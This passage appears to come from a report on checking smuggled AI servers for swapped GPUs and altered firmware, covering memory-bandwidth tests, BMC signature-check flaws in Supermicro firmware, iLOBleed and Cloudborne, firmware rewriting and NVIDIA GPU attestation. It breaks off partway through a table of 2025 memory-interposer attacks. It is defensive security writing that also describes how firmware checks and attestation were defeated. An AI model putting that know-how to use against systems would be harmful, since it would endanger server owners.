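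The repairs include software testing, fixing fans and circuit boards, diagnosing and repairing memory faults, and replacing broken parts. The larger firm also has a room for 256 servers where it tests its work by imitating a customer's data centre. At each of these steps, someone unknown to a later buyer has the hardware open or running, and the repairer has no duty to report it to NVIDIA. The replacement parts also have their own histories. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, found repair shops salvaging chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs and building cards with more memory than any official version. One man its reporters met considered it no big deal to remove a GPU from its board and replace the tiny balls of solder underneath. The outlet also describes a smuggler who tests GPUs on a rig in his Prius as he drives around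 the western United States.

A memory test should check for too much memory as well as too little. Extra memory is mainly a concern with gaming cards, whose memory chips sit on the board around the GPU. On an H100 or H200, the memory is inside the same package as the processor, so a workshop can't add more by soldering chips onto the board.

A repaired GPU and a swapped one can look the same in the inventory, and in China the workshop that could explain the difference is often unnamed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that repairers alter GPUs maliciously, and a good repair may even make the server more reliable.

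### The tests

#### Reconciling the inventory

The company should read each serial number in several ways and compare the results with the manufacturer's parts list. A guide from NVIDIA (2023) lists the methods for a GPU: the printed sticker, nvidia-smi, the BMC's web pages, and Redfish, a standard interface through which other programs can query a BMC. The last two don't need an operating system on the server, although some BMCs can't list GPU serial numbers at all. The methods also aren't fully independent. The BMC and the driver may both read the same stored number, and if someone changed it, both will report the false number.

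Redfish can also supply a production date for the baseboard and each GPU. A GPU made after the server left the factory must be a replacement. In the guide's sample output, the chassis serial number is blank, and the baseboard and a GPU have the same serial number and production date. These values are presumably placeholders, and a receiver shouldn't treat the sample as typical output from a healthy server.

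Other parts, such as network cards, need the same checks. The labels on NVIDIA's network cards show a serial number and the card's network address, according to NVIDIA's *Finding the GUID/MAC and Serial Number on the Adapter Card*. The address is called a MAC on Ethernet and a GUID on InfiniBand, a faster type of network common in AI clusters. Cards that support both have a MAC derived from the GUID, so a forger who changes one must also change the other to match.

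#### Memory size and bandwidth

"H100" is the name of several products. The SXM version is a module that mounts on a baseboard, and the PCIe version is a card that fits an ordinary slot. NVIDIA's datasheet lists both with 80 GB of memory, so memory size alone doesn't distinguish them.

| Model | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 300–350 W |
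| H100 SXM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| H200 SXM | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |

To check the size of a GPU's memory, the company fills it with values that differ from place to place and reads them all back. If the GPU had less memory than it reported, some values would overwrite others or the test would fail. The usable total may be slightly under the advertised figure, because the driver reserves some memory and error correction can take up more.

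To check the bandwidth, it copies a block of data from one part of the GPU's memory to another and times it. A copy reads every byte once and writes it once, so for a block of size *S* copied in time *t*,

bandwidth = 2*S* / *t*.

Copying 30 GB moves 60 GB in total, which takes at least 12.5 milliseconds on an H200 and at least 17.9 on an H100 SXM. Real tests fall somewhat short of the advertised maximum bandwidth. A result of 14 milliseconds, for example, is about 4.3 TB/s, which is plausible for an H200 but impossible for an H100.

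Memory bandwidth is better evidence of a GPU's model than the name it reports, because someone can change the name but can't make slow memory deliver data faster than it is able to. The receiver has to control the test program and the clock, or the result could be faked too. Testing arithmetic speed wouldn't reveal that a seller had replaced an H200 with an H100 SXM, because the two have the same processing power.

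#### Links between the GPUs

The command nvidia-smi can list how the GPUs are connected and the state of each NVLink. On an H100 or H200 baseboard, every GPU should have 18 working links to the switch chips, at 50 GB/s each. If the listing shows GPUs joined in pairs, the server probably contains PCIe cards rather than the baseboard on the invoice. A single missing link is more likely to be caused by a dirty connector, a damaged pin or a badly seated module, any of which could result from careless reassembly.

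NVIDIA's advertised link speed of 900 GB/s adds both directions together, so a healthy GPU will reach less than half that figure in a one-way test. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 450 GB/s per chip, which fits a count of one direction only. The PCIe connection to the host can drop to a lower speed when a GPU is idle, so the company should measure its speed while the GPU is working.

#### Error and wear counters

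GPUs of this kind detect and correct small memory errors and keep a lifetime count of them. An administrator could reset the count on older models, but NVIDIA's tool doesn't offer this for the A100's generation or later ones. The tool can also list memory rows that the GPU has replaced with spares.

Another field gives the total time the GPU has run with its driver loaded, though not every model reports it. These records are stored in a small memory on the GPU's board, which NVIDIA calls the InfoROM, and someone with the right equipment might be able to replace or rewrite it. High counts are therefore stronger evidence than low ones, because a seller is more likely to make a GPU look less worn than more worn.

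#### Sustained load

Finally, the company should run all eight GPUs at full power at the same time, preferably overnight. The GPUs alone can draw up to 5.6 kW, and hours at that load can expose poor cooling and weak power supplies that a five-minute test would miss. NVIDIA's tool lists the reason whenever a GPU slows down. A thermal slowdown suggests a problem with that GPU's cooling, and a "power brake" suggests a problem with the server's power supply. Either one cuts the GPU's speed by half or more. Giving every GPU the same calculation and comparing the answers can also reveal a GPU that makes errors it doesn't report.

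### One server with a GPU that fails

Suppose the German company tests one of its sixteen servers on day 71 and gets the following invented results. The manufacturer shipped the server new on 20 September 2026 and has supplied the serial numbers of its eight GPUs.

| Test | Seven of the GPUs | GPU 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number on the sticker | On the manufacturer's list | On the manufacturer's list |
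| Serial number reported | Same as the sticker | Different, and not on the list |
| Production date | July 2026 | March 2025 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 141 GB |
| Time to copy 30 GB | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| Working NVLinks | 18 | 18 |
| Running time | About 1,100 hours | 9,800 hours |
| Lifetime corrected errors | 0 to 3 | 412 |
| Overnight load | No slowdown | Thermal slowdown after 40 minutes |

GPU 6's memory and links confirm that it is an H200, but it is not the one that left the factory in this server. Its running time would show this even without the serial number, because the GPU has run for 9,800 hours (more than 13 months) and the server shipped only 71 days (1,704 hours) ago.

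One of the original GPUs may have failed on the way, and a repairer may have replaced it with a used one, keeping the old heat sink and its label. Or somebody may have taken a new GPU, put a worn one in its place and moved the sticker to hide the swap. Either could explain the overheating, because a badly refitted heat sink would cause it. The company should first look for the missing serial number in its other fifteen servers, since a technician may simply have mixed up GPUs from the same lot. It should then ask the manufacturer, through counsel, where GPU 6 was first sold. GPU 6 now needs its own rows in the custody ledger, and someone may have exported it unlawfully in a different shipment.

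The seven good GPUs have each run for 1,100 hours, or about 46 days, which also contradicts the broker's written statement that the servers "remained in storage" for 57 days. The documented periods after shipment include only eight days when anyone could have used the servers, and factory testing is unlikely to account for the other 38 days of running time. Somebody with administrator access almost certainly ran this server for more than a month during the undocumented gap. The company should check the other fifteen servers for similar figures before its lawyer writes to the broker again.

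If GPU 6 had been an H100, the company would have found out within minutes, because the card would have shown 80 GB of memory and taken at least 17.9 milliseconds for the copy. The worn H200 passed both tests, so a buyer who ran only those tests would have accepted it.

### What the tests miss

A genuine part that someone has altered passes all of these tests. A GPU with malicious firmware still has its own serial number, 141 GB of memory and 18 links, and an attacker would want it to perform normally. A network card can have the right address and speed while copying traffic to somebody else. The inventory also depends on firmware, so a BMC under an attacker's control can report any serial numbers the attacker chooses.

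The seven GPUs that passed are therefore very probably the ones the manufacturer shipped. But the tests hardly changed the probability that someone altered them. If anything, tampering now looks more likely, because the company has learned that a stranger was running the server during the gap.

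## Finding and replacing altered firmware

Whoever ran the German company's test server during the gap probably had administrator access, which is all that most publicly known ways of altering firmware require. The company has to read the firmware's contents, replace what it can, and list the parts it couldn't check. Looking up version numbers on the server's own management pages isn't enough, because altered firmware could falsify them.

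### What control of each part would give an intruder

| Firmware | Where it usually sits | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | A flash memory chip on the motherboard | Switch the server on or off, watch its console, start it from another disk image, change other firmware |
| Host boot firmware | Another flash chip on the motherboard | Alter the operating system each time it loads |
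| GPUs and GPU baseboard | Chips on the GPU modules and the baseboard | Slow or stop the GPUs; possibly read or corrupt the models and data in their memory |
| Network card | A flash chip on the card | Copy or alter traffic; read the server's main memory, unless the host restricts the card's access |
| Storage drive | Inside the drive | Return altered files, or keep data that the owner thinks is gone |
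| Programmable logic | Inside the logic chip | Disable or damage the board; perhaps interfere with the chips that check other firmware |

The BMC matters most because it gives the broadest access. One security executive, quoted in SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*, compares compromising a BMC to gaining physical access to the server. Workers in a repackaging warehouse already have physical access, but only while the server is there. An altered BMC could give them similar access for years afterwards, provided the new owner connects it to a network that outsiders can reach.

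An intruder can also move from one part to another. Mondoo, which runs a database of known security flaws, describes one in the management controller on NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 baseboards that may let someone with administrator rights on the BMC get the same rights on that controller. Moving from the host to the BMC is often easy too. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, an internal channel called KCS lets the host's operating system give commands to the BMC without a separate password. Altered firmware in one part is therefore a reason to suspect the rest, and a part cleaned while another compromised part is running may not stay clean.

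### How a server checks a signed update

Most servers are meant to accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how Supermicro's BMCs make this check. He works for Binarly, a firmware security company. The details vary between products, but there are three main steps:

1. The BMC reads the manufacturer's public key from its own flash chip and takes the signature from the uploaded update.
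2. It reads a table, inside the update, of the regions that make up the firmware, such as the bootloader (which runs first), the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the file system. It joins the signed regions end to end and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the result.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature against the hash. If they agree, it writes the update to its chip.

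In symbols, if the signed regions are R₁ to Rₙ, the public key is K and the signature is s, the BMC calculates

h = SHA-512(R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ … ‖ Rₙ)

and accepts the update if Verify(K, h, s) succeeds. SHA-512 is the usual hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The mathematics is sound. Nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash, or to sign a new hash without the manufacturer's private key. The known failures come from the choice of K, the choice of regions, and what happens before and after the check.

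K comes from the firmware that is already running. If an intruder has replaced that firmware, K may be the intruder's key, in which case the BMC would accept the intruder's updates and reject the manufacturer's. Manufacturers also sometimes mishandle keys. In July 2024 Supermicro fixed PKfail, a problem in which some of its products shipped with insecure boot keys that a firmware supplier, American Megatrends International (AMI), had provided only as an example.

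An old update's signature stays valid even if the update contains flaws that the manufacturer has since fixed. On the Supermicro X13SEM-F motherboard, Ivanov could downgrade the BMC firmware from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. An intruder can use such a downgrade to restore a flaw that the owner thinks is fixed.

Good designs check the firmware again each time the device starts. Supermicro's documentation describes the X13SEM-F as having a root of trust, a component that is assumed to be correct and from which all other checks start. Ivanov found that the start-up check covered only the bootloader, so an altered kernel ran without being checked.

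A technician with the case open can also write to the flash chip directly. This bypasses the update check, so only the start-up check or a separate security chip, like the ones in NVIDIA's servers, can stop the altered firmware from running.

### The flaw that Supermicro fixed three times

In January 2025 Supermicro announced a flaw in its BMC firmware, CVE-2024-10237, that Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's security research team had found. The update itself contained the table of regions that the signature should cover, and the BMC trusted that table. An attacker could rewrite the table so that the BMC checked the hash of the genuine code but then ran different code.

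Supermicro restricted what the table could contain. Binarly found a way around the restrictions (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in a different group of Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). Supermicro disclosed both in September 2025. Binarly then bypassed the fixes for these flaws, and Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026.

After that round, Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the code for two motherboards and concluded that the check now works. The BMC verifies that the signature covers the table it used. The new rules also blocked his attempts to install older, vulnerable versions. He cautioned that Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, and that on the X13SEM-F the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already controls the BMC could perhaps skip it.

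Binarly sells firmware-scanning software and has an interest in alarming people, but there is little doubt that the flaws it reported were real, since it supplied working demonstrations and Supermicro confirmed each one. Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use of the flaws, and GCVE (2025) reproduces the public record for CVE-2025-7937, which lists no exploitation. This is only mildly reassuring for a diverted server, because neither Supermicro nor the people who keep such records can see what happens to a server while smugglers have it.

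The severity score is also a poor guide to the risk in smuggled servers. Supermicro rates the January 2026 flaws at 7.2 out of 10, which takes into account that an attacker needs administrator rights. Those rights are hard to get in a well-run data centre, but whoever unpacks the server in a warehouse can probably get them within minutes.

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe shipments to China in spring 2025, after the first fix but before the second and third. If those servers contained affected motherboards, their BMCs would have accepted altered firmware from someone who knew how to prepare it. Supermicro's January 2026 bulletin lists more than a hundred affected motherboards by their own model numbers, not by server model, so a holder has to find the number on the board and look it up.

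### Flaws in other firmware

AMI sells its MegaRAC BMC firmware to many server makers. A flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker bypass the login. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. It was apparently the first BMC flaw listed there, according to Eclypsium, the security company that discovered it. According to NIST's vulnerability database, federal agencies had three weeks to fix affected products or stop using them. CISA didn't name the attackers or their victims, but its listing is still better evidence than any of the Supermicro bulletins because it concerns real attacks and not just laboratory demonstrations.

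In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, announced 123 more BMC flaws across eight vendors. Network World reports that attackers could previously get into about 12% of BMCs on companies' internal networks without cracking a password, and that Moore's findings raised this to about a third. On 15 September, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that Supermicro uses in its newest servers and NVIDIA uses in its BlueField data processing units. The German company's servers left the factory five days later. If their BMCs run OpenBMC, they may well have shipped without a fix.

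Other findings of the year came from customers and from the manufacturers' own advisories:

- In April Cisco fixed a flaw that let an attacker change any user's password on its servers' management controller, including an administrator's, without logging in. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) found no sign that attackers were using it.
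- In June Supermicro credited security testers at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, with finding a flaw that lets a BMC administrator run unauthorised commands. Supermicro lists "permanent compromise of the controller" among the possible effects.
- In July Supermicro announced CVE-2026-3821, another way for a logged-in user to run code on the BMC. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) gives it a score of 8.8.

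Much less has been published about GPU firmware. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* describes a configuration error in the firmware of NVIDIA's H100-generation and Blackwell systems that could let an attacker switch on an unsafe level of debugging access. The main effect listed is that the GPU might stop working, and the severity score is only 4.2. None of these advisories describes altered GPU firmware stealing a model. That may mean NVIDIA's protections are good, or that few outsiders have the equipment and documentation to look. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own researchers found 18 flaws in one BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. A comparable public study of GPU firmware would be very useful to a receiver.

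### Two changes that survived cleaning

In 2019 Eclypsium tested whether a cloud provider would notice altered BMC firmware when a rented server passed from one customer to the next. It rented a whole server from IBM, changed one bit in the BMC firmware, created an extra BMC account and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there. Eclypsium called the problem Cloudborne, and IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware between customers. The test is seven years old, covered one provider and used a harmless change. But IBM missed that change even though it was honest, had a cleaning procedure and knew exactly who had held the server, and the buyer of a diverted server can't count on any of those conditions.

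In a real attack reported in 2021, the iLOBleed implant infected the BMCs of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers, wiped their drives and came back after administrators reinstalled the operating system. Spider's Web's *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* (2026) notes that it exploited a flaw the manufacturer had fixed four years earlier. Amnpardaz, the Iranian security company that discovered the implant, found that a firmware update could appear to succeed and show the new version number while the old, infected firmware stayed in place.

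A receiver who tries to replace a BMC's firmware through the BMC's own web page could be deceived in the same way, because the existing firmware reports whether the update succeeded. That report is good evidence only if the existing firmware can be trusted.

### The cleaning procedure

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) divide firmware security into three tasks. The first is to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, mainly through signed updates. The second is to detect changes that get through, if possible before the altered code runs. The third is to recover by restoring a version known to be good. Supermicro lists SP 800-193 among the standards for its recent servers but warns that some features don't apply to every product.

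A receiver can't change how well the firmware was protected during the gap in custody, and automatic detection of changes depends on components that a stranger had access to. The receiver can do the most at the recovery stage, as long as it doesn't rely on the server's automatic recovery, which restores firmware from a spare copy in the machine. That copy may be out of date or altered too.

#### Isolate the machine

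The company should disconnect the server from the mains and from every network, including the management network. It should also check what BIS has permitted. Rewriting firmware probably counts as servicing under General Prohibition Ten, so the company should mention it in the request for permission. Rewriting also destroys evidence, which is a good reason to keep a complete copy of what it overwrites.

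#### Read the firmware by an outside path

For the BMC and the host's boot firmware, a technician can attach an inexpensive device called a programmer to the flash chip and copy its contents to a separate, trusted computer. The server stays unplugged, so neither the BMC nor the host processor can interfere. Other components on the board sometimes disturb the reading, and the technician may then have to remove the chip. Reading each chip twice and comparing the copies will catch most errors. (This assumes that the flash chip is an ordinary one. Finding a substitute chip designed to show a clean copy is a job for the physical inspection.)

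#### Compare it with the manufacturer's image

The company should download the reference image from the manufacturer, never from the seller, and check its hash against the published one. The image has to be the same version as the firmware on the chip, or nearly everything will differ. Some manufacturers distribute encrypted images, which an outsider may not be able to compare with the chip's firmware without help.

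A chip never matches the image completely, because it also stores settings, logs and accounts. The comparison therefore goes region by region. These invented results are for a BMC in one of the German company's servers:

| Region | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | Identical | No sign of a change |
| Kernel | 512 bytes differ | Needs an explanation before anyone starts the server |
| File system | Identical | No sign of a change |
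| Settings and logs | Differ | Expected, but may contain unknown accounts or keys |

In one demonstration, Binarly changed 512 bytes of a Supermicro kernel, less than a thousandth of one percent of a 64-megabyte chip. Nobody would notice the change by reading through the data, but a program that compares the data with genuine firmware finds it in seconds. The comparison checks where each piece of code is as well as whether the genuine code is present, so it also catches changes of the kind behind CVE-2024-10237, which the BMC's own signature check missed.

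If the BMC firmware differs, the company should stop, keep the chip's contents and call its lawyer. It should then read the chips in the other fifteen servers before switching any of them on again.

#### Rewrite it

Identical firmware doesn't strictly need rewriting, but the settings need clearing, and the company will probably want a newer version anyway. Before restoring power, the technician uses the programmer to rewrite both the BMC's chip and the boot firmware's chip, including any spare copies of the firmware, because altered firmware left on one chip might rewrite the other. The technician then has to re-enter the serial number and network addresses, preferably by hand from the company's own records.

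Firmware on the remaining parts is harder to replace, since most of them accept it only through the running server. The security chips in NVIDIA's own eight-GPU servers have separate update procedures, so replacing the BMC's firmware doesn't replace theirs. According to a Dell support article for *PowerEdge* servers, the BMC lists the H100 baseboard only while the server is on. The receiver therefore can't update the baseboard through the BMC with everything else switched off. The update has to pass through the baseboard's existing firmware, which may itself have been altered.

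#### Replace the keys and passwords

Previous administrators may have kept the BMC's passwords or copied its private keys, so the company should delete every account and create new credentials. Restoring the factory password isn't enough. Lava, the firm that found the China Telecom GPUs, scanned the internet in May 2026 and recovered the factory-style passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed GPU provider, according to BTW Media. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026) reports that recovering such a password takes an hour or less, even though each machine has a different one. If the password is on a label, someone in a warehouse may be able to just read it.

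The company also needs to reset the host's boot keys to its own keys or the manufacturer's current ones. According to Network World, Moore advises putting BMCs on a separate network, turning off the KCS channel where nobody needs it, and using Redfish instead of the older IPMI management protocol. These steps would also limit what an implant could do if the cleaning missed it.

#### Check for older vulnerable versions

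Genuine firmware can still be unsafe. Someone who planned to regain access to a server could have installed an old genuine version with a known flaw, which would leave no altered code to find. The company should therefore compare every version number with the manufacturer's security bulletins. Some Supermicro boards need an intermediate "transition" version before the January 2026 fix can be installed, so a technician who skips the release notes may leave the update unfinished.

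After the servers have run in isolation for about a week, the technician should unplug one or two of them and read their chips again. If a region that should never change has changed, some other part of the server is rewriting it.

Opening a server, reading two chips twice, writing them and reassembling the server might take an hour and a half. Sixteen servers would take 24 hours of work, or three working days, plus the time for ordinary updates to everything else.

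### What a receiver can't read or rewrite

The answers here vary between models, but this is roughly what an owner without special help can expect:

| Part | Read it without relying on its own firmware? | Rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Yes, from the flash chip | Yes |
| Host boot firmware | Yes, from the flash chip | Yes |
| GPUs and GPU baseboard | Rarely; the chips are hard to reach and there may be nothing public to compare them with | Only with signed updates, through the running server |
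| Security chips | No | Only with signed updates that the chip accepts |
| Programmable logic | Usually not | Through the server maker's updates |
| Network cards | Sometimes, from a flash chip on the card | Yes |
| Drives | Not in practice | Through the maker's updates |
| Power supplies | Not in practice | On some models |

Some code is permanently built into a chip at the factory. The receiver can't read or replace it, but a warehouse crew couldn't have changed it either.

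Several of these parts are better replaced than cleaned. New network cards, drives and power supplies from an authorised seller cost little compared with the GPUs, and installing them removes three rows of the table. Replacing the baseboard doesn't make sense, because it is the reason for buying the server. After a thorough cleaning, most of the remaining doubt is therefore about the most valuable part. To check that part, the receiver has to rely on measurements of the running firmware that the GPU signs itself.

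NVIDIA's larger systems have more firmware to check. The company's guide to the GB200, which fills a rack, includes separate firmware for the network switches, their BMCs and the shelves of power supplies. To run only some of the rack's trays, a receiver may need switches that belonged to someone else, and those switches have their own chain of custody.

### When the manufacturer refuses to help

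NVIDIA refuses to support diverted systems. How much this hinders replacing altered firmware depends on who built the server, because the company that sells a server usually supplies its firmware.

NVIDIA distributes firmware packages for its DGX servers, including the files for the GPU tray, through its Enterprise Support Portal. In *Looking for NVIDIA DGX A100 System Firmware Update utility*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone replying to an owner of A100s in a Dell server directs only DGX owners to the portal. Dell's *PowerEdge* article on GPU firmware shows where to find H100 files on Dell's support site, and Supermicro offers BMC updates for download on its own site. A holder of a smuggled Supermicro or Dell server may therefore be able to get much of the firmware without contacting NVIDIA.

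The availability of firmware for network equipment varies. NVIDIA publishes a software bundle for its BlueField data processing units, but in *Where can I download the firmware for BlueField2 DPU controller?*, a forum user who had tried the bundle reported that it lacked the firmware for the unit's separate controller. NVIDIA's representative had already suggested opening a support case, which the user understood to be a paid service. Paid support doesn't cover all hardware. NVIDIA (2025) offers troubleshooting for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 modules that mount on baseboards, but not for PCIe cards.

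A holder who can't use the official source might get the firmware package from another customer or a repair shop. A genuine package will have a valid signature wherever it came from. But a part with a flawed signature check might accept a fake one, and someone could offer a genuine package that is three years old. The holder should at least get the expected hash from a customer who has no connection with whoever supplied the package.

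If the manufacturer refuses support, a borrowed firmware file doesn't solve every problem. If 512 bytes of a kernel differ, only the manufacturer can say with authority whether some customer received a special version. If a failed update disables a GPU, a repair shop in Shenzhen may be able to fix the board, but it can't sign firmware. Each new flaw also requires a new file, so an owner who loses access to updates will still be running the old firmware when researchers publish flaws that attackers can use.

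The German company should ask the manufacturer for help before rewriting any firmware. If the manufacturer refuses, the company's only way to restore a server after a failed update may be to use the copies it read from the chips, which contain the firmware it was trying to remove.

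## What attestation can and cannot prove

The German company can't read its GPUs' firmware from outside, but it can check the firmware through attestation. Each GPU measures its firmware and signs the measurements with a key that only that GPU holds. A program called a verifier then compares the measurements with values the manufacturer has published. NVIDIA says this proves that a GPU is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware". That is mostly right, but the GPU doesn't measure the rest of the server.

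### From the key in the chip to a verdict

NVIDIA publishes overviews of the process but not a full specification. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from patents, open-source drivers and messages they intercepted on an H100 server. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI on confidential data, describes the later steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses in the GPU's silicon. Every GPU has a different one, nobody can rewrite it, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it.
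2. Each time the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from measurements of its hardware, and signs it with the identity key.
3. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU.
4. The GPU returns its measurements, which are mostly hashes of firmware, together with the nonce and a signature.
5. The GPU supplies a chain of five certificates, which leads from NVIDIA's root certificate down to the attestation key. The verifier checks each signature in the chain and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates.
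6. The verifier reads the GPU's firmware and driver versions, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions, and compares them with the measurements.
7. If everything agrees, the verdict is a success.

The GPU and the driver talk to each other in SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, a standard from the industry body DMTF. It defines how one component asks another for its certificates and measurements. In simplified form, if N is the nonce, m₁ to mₙ are the measurements, r₁ to rₙ are the reference values, K is the public attestation key and s is the signature, the verifier accepts the answer if

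Verify(K, H(N ‖ m₁ ‖ … ‖ mₙ), s) succeeds and mᵢ = rᵢ for every i,

where H is a hash function. The nonce stops anyone from replaying an old answer. SPDM makes it 32 bytes long, so the chance that a recorded answer happens to contain the right one is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

The single verdict summarises about thirty results, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists. They include whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, whether debugging is enabled, and the GPU's firmware version and unique identifier. The company should save all the results, because some problems don't change the verdict.

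Outsiders can't easily tell what every measurement covers. There are two sets of reference values, one for the firmware stored on the GPU's board and one for the driver, which loads more firmware into the GPU at each start. One developer asked on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and Gu and colleagues complain more generally that NVIDIA leaves many technical details undefined.

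A GPU can fail attestation without having been tampered with. On some H100-generation GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels during diagnostics, which changes the measurements and causes attestation to fail with certain older drivers. A diverted GPU that was repaired before it was smuggled could fail for this reason. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends a different driver version for several kinds of failure, so it makes sense to try that before suspecting tampering.

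### Checking the other parts

Some network cards also support attestation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 cards and its BlueField-3 data processing unit. NVIDIA stores an identity certificate in the ConnectX-7's write-protected memory during production. Each time the card starts, it creates further certificates containing hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, reference values are available for all four products. A GPU's attestation result doesn't cover the network card beside it, so each card needs a separate check.

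These checks identify genuine parts but don't show whether the parts belong together. A platform certificate can help. It lists a computer's components as they left the factory, usually with models and serial numbers. The manufacturer signs the list and ties it to a security chip in the machine. The receiver checks the signature, confirms that the security chip is the right one, and compares the list with the machine's current components.

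*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022, NIST SP 1800-34) demonstrated this approach on laptops and servers with manufacturers including Dell, HP and Intel. The manufacturers stored verifiable information about each device when they built it, and the demonstration used that information to check the device's components on delivery and during use. It didn't cover eight-GPU AI servers, whose component list would have to include the baseboard and everything on it.

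A platform certificate is a much better reference than a seller's parts list because a smuggler can't rewrite it without the manufacturer's key. But if a server doesn't already have one, neither the receiver nor a broker can create it, since by then nobody outside the factory can vouch for the original parts. Checking a server against its certificate also depends on the data its parts report, so a network card with a copied serial number would match. And a legitimate repair causes a mismatch unless the repairer added a signed record of the change, which an unofficial workshop in Shenzhen couldn't do.

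### One server with a replaced network card

Suppose one of the German company's servers came with a platform certificate. The company checks the server's network card and one of its H200 GPUs, with these invented results:

| Check | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| GPU certificates and nonce | Valid, and the nonce matches | A genuine NVIDIA GPU produced this answer just now |
| GPU measurements | Match the reference values for version 96.00.9F.00.01 | Nobody has altered the measured firmware |
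| GPU firmware version | Older than 96.00.D9.00 | The firmware is outdated |
| Network card's certificates and measurements | Valid, and they match | The card is a genuine ConnectX-7 with NVIDIA's firmware |
| Platform certificate | Lists a different serial number for the network card | Someone replaced the card after the server left the factory |

The GPU passes attestation even though its firmware is outdated, because the verifier compares the firmware with the reference values for its own version. A genuine old version therefore passes unless NVIDIA has withdrawn those values. The company checking the GPU has to set its own minimum version and compare the firmware's version number with it. NVIDIA's release notes for a 2025 driver list 96.00.D9.00 as the minimum firmware for running an H100 or H200 in the mode that protects confidential data, so the company may need an older driver to get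 a report from this GPU. Gu and colleagues obtained a report from an H100 with even older firmware.

After updating the firmware, the company should run the check again with a new nonce. This tests the update better than checking the version number on the BMC's web page, because the GPU signs a measurement of what it is running.

The card needs a different response. It passed its own attestation, so it was probably installed as a repair, and the manufacturer can try to trace it by its serial number. If someone had altered its firmware, the hashes should have differed from the reference values. A counterfeit card would have had no valid certificate. An older model, such as a ConnectX-6, isn't on NVIDIA's list, so the company would have had to rely on a label and a reported serial number.

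None of the five results shows who replaced the card or what else they did while the case was open. A component soldered to the motherboard has no certificate and nothing measures it, so it doesn't appear in any report. The drives and power supplies need their own checks, if those models offer any.

### What a successful verdict leaves open

The GPU's measurements describe the firmware it loaded when it last started. If someone installed other firmware in October and restored the genuine version in November, an attestation report made in December would look the same as one from a GPU that nobody had touched. Attestation can show that the GPUs are running genuine firmware now, but it can't show what the stranger who used one of the servers during the gap ran on its GPUs.

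Attestation can't confirm the invoice either. GPU 6, the worn H200 in the server the company tested earlier, has its own valid key and would pass as easily as the seven original GPUs. The attestation report's unique identifier would help only if the manufacturer or a previous owner had recorded which server that GPU belonged to.

Attestation also doesn't remove the need to trust NVIDIA. The company makes the key, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values, so if it signed malicious firmware, a GPU running it would pass.

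The design is fairly strong, though, against the changes that a warehouse crew could most easily make. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which an attacker may rewrite the GPU's firmware, reach the GPU through the BMC, or remove and reinstall it. NVIDIA's design is meant to withstand all three. It does not cover attacks that open the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside. Those are difficult and would probably destroy the GPU, so a crew that wanted to sell it would have little reason to try them.

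### The interposer attacks of 2025

NVIDIA designed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data while it is in use so that whoever operates the server can't read it. The GPU relies on the host processor for this. The processor first creates a protected virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and the virtual machine then sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. The virtual machine has full control of the GPU's settings, so anyone who gets into the virtual machine can undo the GPU's protection.

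In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on the processor side of this arrangement. All three used a memory interposer.

| Attack | Platform | Reported cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX (an older Intel feature) and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Redirected memory traffic to get around the encryption |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Read memory traffic and recovered an attestation key |
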